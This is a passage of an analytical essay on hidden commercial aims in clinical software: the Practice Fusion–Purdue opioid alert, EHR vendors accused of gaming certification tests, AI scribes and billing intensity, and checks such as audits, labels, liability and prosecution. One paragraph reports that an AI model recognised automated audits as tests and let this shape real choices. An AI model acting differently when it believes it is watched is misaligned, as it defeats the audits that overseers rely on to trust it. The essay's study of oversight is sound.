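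The same article shows why it matters which financial facts a label covers. Medicare is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Part of their pay comes from the money saved by denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Nonalgorithmic calls the payment arrangement the kind of fact that the label existed to reveal. But a label modelled on HTI-1 would have named whoever funded the software's development and could have left out the fee that depends on denials. The Texas figures do not show that the fee influenced the software, since a cautious system that passed every doubtful request to a person would produce similar numbers.

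### Enforcing existing law

Prosecutors can already act against some hidden aims without a special rule for algorithms. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay, or accept, anything of value in return for recommending a product or service that Medicare or another federal health programme covers. A drug company that pays a software company to recommend its drug can therefore break the law even if no doctor receives any money. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. Since 2010, a claim that results from a kickback has counted as false. The Justice Department used these laws against the health-record company Practice Fusion over opioid alerts that a drug maker had paid for.

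Enforcement has advantages over Char's reviews. Prosecutors can compel people to hand over contracts and emails, so they do not have to rely on someone volunteering information. The False Claims Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, which gives employees who know about a scheme a strong reason to report it. The interviewee who told Char about the plan to hide deaths in observation could not expect such a reward.

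That plan also shows the limits of these laws. A hospital that asks its own staff to build a tool that improves its death rate has not paid anyone for a recommendation, so the kickback law would not apply. It would not apply to the cost-predicting algorithm either, and it does not cover products that only private insurers pay for. Prosecutors also have to prove intent, which the audit of the invented drug tool could not do. The approaches work better together here, because investigators can use an unexplained gap in an audit to decide where to look, and can compare a signed statement of funding or purpose with the company's emails.

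### Making developers liable

Liability also avoids the problem of intent, because the developer pays for harm whatever its motive was. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) used principles of bioethics to derive rules for evaluating autonomous diagnostic systems, which reach clinical decisions without a clinician's oversight. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* gives the example of LumineticsCore, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, and contrasts such systems with assistive tools, which might show a radiologist the probability that an X-ray is abnormal. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char proposed that the creator of an autonomous system should assume liability for harm its diagnoses cause, provided the clinic uses the system properly and for its approved purpose.

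A family doctor may use an autonomous diagnostic system because they cannot diagnose the disease unaided, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing the system's mistake. The company chose the design and the threshold and is best placed to improve them. The American Medical Association also recommends that developers of autonomous systems accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*. An insurer would then have its own reasons to examine the tool before covering it, at no cost to the hospital.

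Abràmoff's company sells an autonomous diagnostic system, so his interest also matters, although it is less clear whether it favors accepting liability. Accepting liability costs the company money, but it also reassures doctors considering the product, and a small competitor may find the insurance hard to afford.

The proposal has a more serious weakness as a protection against hidden aims, because most of the 2018 warning concerned tools that only advise, and the clinician usually remains responsible when using those. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts take this view, and adds that doctors may eventually face claims for ignoring AI that has become part of standard care. A doctor who didn't know that someone had paid for a recommendation could then be at legal risk for rejecting it, and also for following it if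 it harmed the patient.

A lawsuit also requires a patient who was hurt and knows it. In the invented audit, many of the 320 patients outside the guideline might have taken an unnecessary drug and felt no worse. The patients whom the cost-predicting algorithm passed over could not have known that they had missed a place in a programme. Liability could even encourage unnecessary testing. If a company has to pay for each disease its screening tool misses but not for each unnecessary follow-up test, it has a reason to lower the threshold for flagging patients.

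Char's other proposals could remove some of these weaknesses. A hospital could require the vendor of an advisory tool to compensate it for any harm connected with a financial interest the vendor had not declared. This would make concealment expensive even where the clinician remains legally responsible. The declaration of intended use would also help settle who pays. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* notes that the software that causes harm often differs from the original, and that an institution that customises a tool can share responsibility for it. If the hospital in the invented audit had lowered the threshold itself, or had used a tool for something its maker had warned against, the vendor could cite the declaration and the hospital would be responsible for the result.

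## Evidence on whether hidden aims occur and would be caught

When Char, Shah and Magnus published their article in March 2018, they gave no example of a clinical tool with a hidden aim, but one was already in use. A health-record company was showing doctors across the United States an alert that an opioid maker had paid for. The public learned of it in January 2020, when prosecutors charged the health-record company.

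### The opioid alert in Practice Fusion's software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free electronic health-record software and earned money by selling drug companies the decision-support alerts that appeared in it. The Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the formal criminal charge, uses internal emails to reconstruct one of these sales, to a buyer it calls "Pharma Co. X". The department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* identifies the buyer as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

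Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013, at first about software that would screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped that idea. By 2015 Purdue was concerned that doctors were prescribing lower doses as the dangers of opioids became better known, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could counteract this. Its staff calculated that Purdue would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it spent. An account director told colleagues to leave this figure out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person. The proposal also included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

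Purdue paid $959,700 from the marketing budgets of its three extended-release opioids, which act over many hours. Its leading one was labeled only for pain that needs daily, round-the-clock, long-term treatment and that other treatments cannot control.

The alert went live in July 2016 and worked in three steps:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten.
2. If a patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient.
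3. If the pain scores stayed high, or a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to make a treatment plan and supplied a menu of options.

The menu listed ten options in alphabetical order, including biofeedback, physical therapy, surgery and "Opioid Therapy", which was followed by a mention of extended-release drugs in brackets. Purdue's head of marketing had asked to see a mock-up before approving the project, and Practice Fusion's account director had added extended-release opioids to the mock-up. The menu named no Purdue product, but doctors saw the same menu for patients whose pain was not severe and for those who had never taken an opioid. Four months before the launch, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and to start with an immediate-release opioid if they did prescribe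 one. A physician at each company read this advice and still approved the alert.

The companies promised in their contract to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of Purdue's products. But according to a summary that circulated inside both companies, the project's "primary goal" was "to increase Rx" (prescriptions) for Purdue's drugs. In December 2016, Practice Fusion showed Purdue its own data on five kinds of pain drug. Extended-release opioids came last, with pain falling in only 39% of the patients who took them, but the companies did not change the alert.

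It ran until spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. Prosecutors said that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and attributed tens of thousands of extra prescriptions to it. That estimate is weaker than the evidence about intent, because the later steps appeared only for patients in pain, so the doctors who saw them may already have been treating more such patients. The prosecutors did not explain how they accounted for this.

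Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid company, Purdue, in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. It accepted a statement of facts as "true and accurate" in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), under which prosecutors suspended the charges for three years as long as it complied with the terms. The department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* lists about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million in civil settlements. Practice Fusion also had to publish documents about the scheme and get an independent body's approval for any future sponsored alert. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020, and its chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert in Practice Fusion's software was to increase opioid sales.

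The civil settlements also covered thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored. Practice Fusion admitted nothing about those, and no court has ruled on them. If the allegations are true, the company regularly sold influence over doctors.

The opioid alert fits the last of the four possibilities in the 2018 article almost exactly, because it was decision support that made money for its designer and sponsor without the doctors' knowledge. It shows that companies will sell a hidden aim when they can. But the alert was conventional software, built from fixed thresholds and a fixed menu, and the scheme did not require machine learning.

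### Software made to pass certification tests

Two other health-record companies settled claims that more closely resemble the Volkswagen case. Around that time, the government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt certified record software, and vendors had to pass an independent body's tests for certification.

One requirement was that the software be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its program. It also alleged that the software did not reliably check for drug interactions in some situations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The company and several of its employees settled in May 2017, almost a year before Char and colleagues published their warning. In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*,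 health IT expert Stanley Nachimson compared the case to Volkswagen's and said the vendor had "figured out a way to beat the process".

NextGen Healthcare paid $31 million in 2023 over government allegations that it used an auxiliary product designed only to run the certification tests, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*. The software it then released allegedly could not record vital signs or create complete clinical summaries.

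Both cases rest on allegations. Commins (2023) reported in *NextGen Will Pay $31M to Settle False Claims Allegations* that NextGen denied them and said it had settled to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit. eClinicalWorks said it had cooperated fully with an investigation centred on technical certification requirements, according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

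Even if every allegation is true, neither product detected a test and changed its behaviour, as a defeat device does. eClinicalWorks' program would have handled only the 16 codes that the examiners were going to ask about, but it would have worked the same way everywhere. NextGen would have shown the examiners something different from what it sold. Both cases also concerned missing functions, not slanted advice. They support a narrower part of the 2018 warning, that a vendor of medical software may deceive the people who check it.

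The cases also differ in how easily a user could have noticed the problem. The eClinicalWorks lawsuit came from Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency and who received about $30 million of the settlement. The NextGen lawsuit came from two health professionals at a facility that used the company's software. Someone who uses a record system every day has a fair chance of noticing that it can't do what it was certified to do. A doctor using the opioid alert would have been less likely to notice a problem, because the alert worked.

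None of this evidence shows how common hidden aims are. By 2023, federal prosecutors in Vermont had resolved five investigations into misconduct by health-record companies, but they had sought out such misconduct, and not every case involved influence on treatment.

### Present-day AI and higher billing

The best evidence of commercial pressure on newer tools concerns billing. An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. American doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, which pay more for more complex visits, so a fuller note can justify a higher charge. Some scribes also suggest billing codes. The share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to a survey that GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* cites.

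Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, over nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The adopters' billable work rose by 5.8%, and insurers did not refuse more of their claims. The increase was worth roughly $3,000 a year for each physician, according to Advisory Board (2026). Advisory Board also notes that doctors who spend less time on notes may see more patients, so some of the gain may be payment for extra care.

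Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that use AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points (HLTH, 2026). Trilliant thought better documentation was the likely reason. The rise is hard to attribute to AI because the period began years before AI scribes were common, and national rules for coding visits changed during it.

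Insurers have made a stronger accusation. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, estimated that a sharp rise in patients with complex diagnoses added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025, and said that hospitals' AI coding tools had contributed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about 70% of that amount came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery. Software can easily find these diagnoses because a single laboratory value may be enough to support one. The association found no matching change in the care that patients received. An earlier analysis of maternity care, described in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, found that many women whose records contained a costly diagnosis never had a transfusion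 or other appropriate treatment for it.

The hospitals reply that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler cases out of hospital, and says that hospitals have a legal duty to code correctly. The companies that make billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Each side has money at stake. An earlier version of the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses large insurers of adding unsupported diagnoses themselves.

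The insurers' finding that treatment did not change is worth taking seriously, but it does not prove that the diagnoses were false, because a mild anaemia, for example, can be real and need no treatment. Insurance claims also do not normally record whether a person or a program first suggested a diagnosis.

Vendors of AI scribes advertise the aim of raising revenue. Ambience promotes a figure of more than $13,000 in extra annual revenue per clinician, according to HIT Consultant. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that one health system had gained $1,004 per provider a month, a figure from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates such tools. Hospitals know about this aim when they buy the software, but patients may not, since someone who agrees to let software record a visit has little reason to think about the bill. The commercial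 aim is therefore only partly hidden, and whether it produces false diagnoses is unproven. The commercial aim in the Medicare pilot WISeR is also public, and its effect on the software is also unproven.

Higher billing is still relevant to the 2018 warning about quality metrics. Public ratings commonly adjust a hospital's death rate for how ill its patients were. A tool that finds more secondary diagnoses makes patients look sicker, so the same number of deaths can produce a better rating. A hospital that uses such a tool for billing could therefore get a better rating without asking for one.

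### Whether the proposed checks would have worked

Practice Fusion's records make it possible to ask what each kind of check would have found in a case where the answer is known.

The results of interviews like Char's would have depended on whom the interviewer met. The obvious person to ask was the account director, Steven Mack. In 2021 Mack admitted deleting hundreds of files to obstruct the investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. Practice Fusion told prosecutors several times that it had found nothing troubling. Even when one of Purdue's own lawyers raised doubts in December 2016 and asked for a legal review, Practice Fusion sent materials that did not mention the commercial aim.

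Several people inside the companies were uneasy. In 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions "has legal implications". In 2016 another complained that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", an increase in prescriptions, as the main objective. A Purdue physician's written list of concerns included whether the project was a study or marketing. An interviewer who reached any of them might have heard the truth, as Char did about the request to predict deaths within 24 hours. Someone reviewing the software at a hospital that used it would probably have met only the sales staff and the doctors. In the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), a dermatologist who had used Practice Fusion for five years said she did not recall seeing such an alert.

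An audit would have had a better chance, provided the auditor chose the right measure. Anyone who compared the menu with the 2016 guidelines could have seen that the menu offered extended-release opioids to patients who should not start on them. That would have justified removing the alert even if nobody learned who had paid for it. An audit of prescriptions would have needed data from many practices, because even nearly 100,000 extra prescriptions would be fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts, too few for a single clinic to notice. An auditor who compared a test copy with the live version would probably have found nothing.

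The companies' published results show how the wrong measure can mislead. Their poster at a public symposium reported that the share of treatment plans with opioid therapy fell from 33.1% to 20.2%. A reader would have concluded that the alert reduced opioid use, but the poster gave no figures for actual opioid prescriptions. It also did not mention that Purdue's marketers had helped design and pay for the alert.

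General-purpose AI models may make audits harder, because they sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour. A model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which needed engineers to write the detection software. This is a reason to distrust a test that finds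 no problems, but it is not evidence that a model serves anyone's commercial interest.

The contract made Purdue the funding source, so a label like the one HTI-1 later required for predictive tools would have had to name it. It is less certain that doctors would then have resisted the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, so disclosure left those people worse off.

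Later work gives a reason to keep disclosure anyway. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. They were more likely to decline it if they knew they would have to disclose it. Practice Fusion's staff behaved as if they understood this, since they kept the expected return out of every document a lawyer might read. A label naming Purdue on the alert might have done little for a busy doctor but still have stopped the sale, because an alert that openly came from an opioid maker would have been worth much less to Purdue.

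Only the investigators established the hidden aim, and it took them a long time. Practice Fusion tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company in writing that it was not cooperating, then continued part of the investigation covertly. The company removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges, almost three years after the opioid alert went live. The investigators had two advantages that they could not count on in other cases. A drug company had paid a software company, so the kickback law applied, and the people involved had written down what they wanted.

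Insurers may be the most persistent check on hidden aims that cost them money. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* reports that since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher charge. Cigna can do this without proving what an AI scribe's designers intended. But an insurer would have no such financial reason to object to a tool that saved money by giving patients less care.
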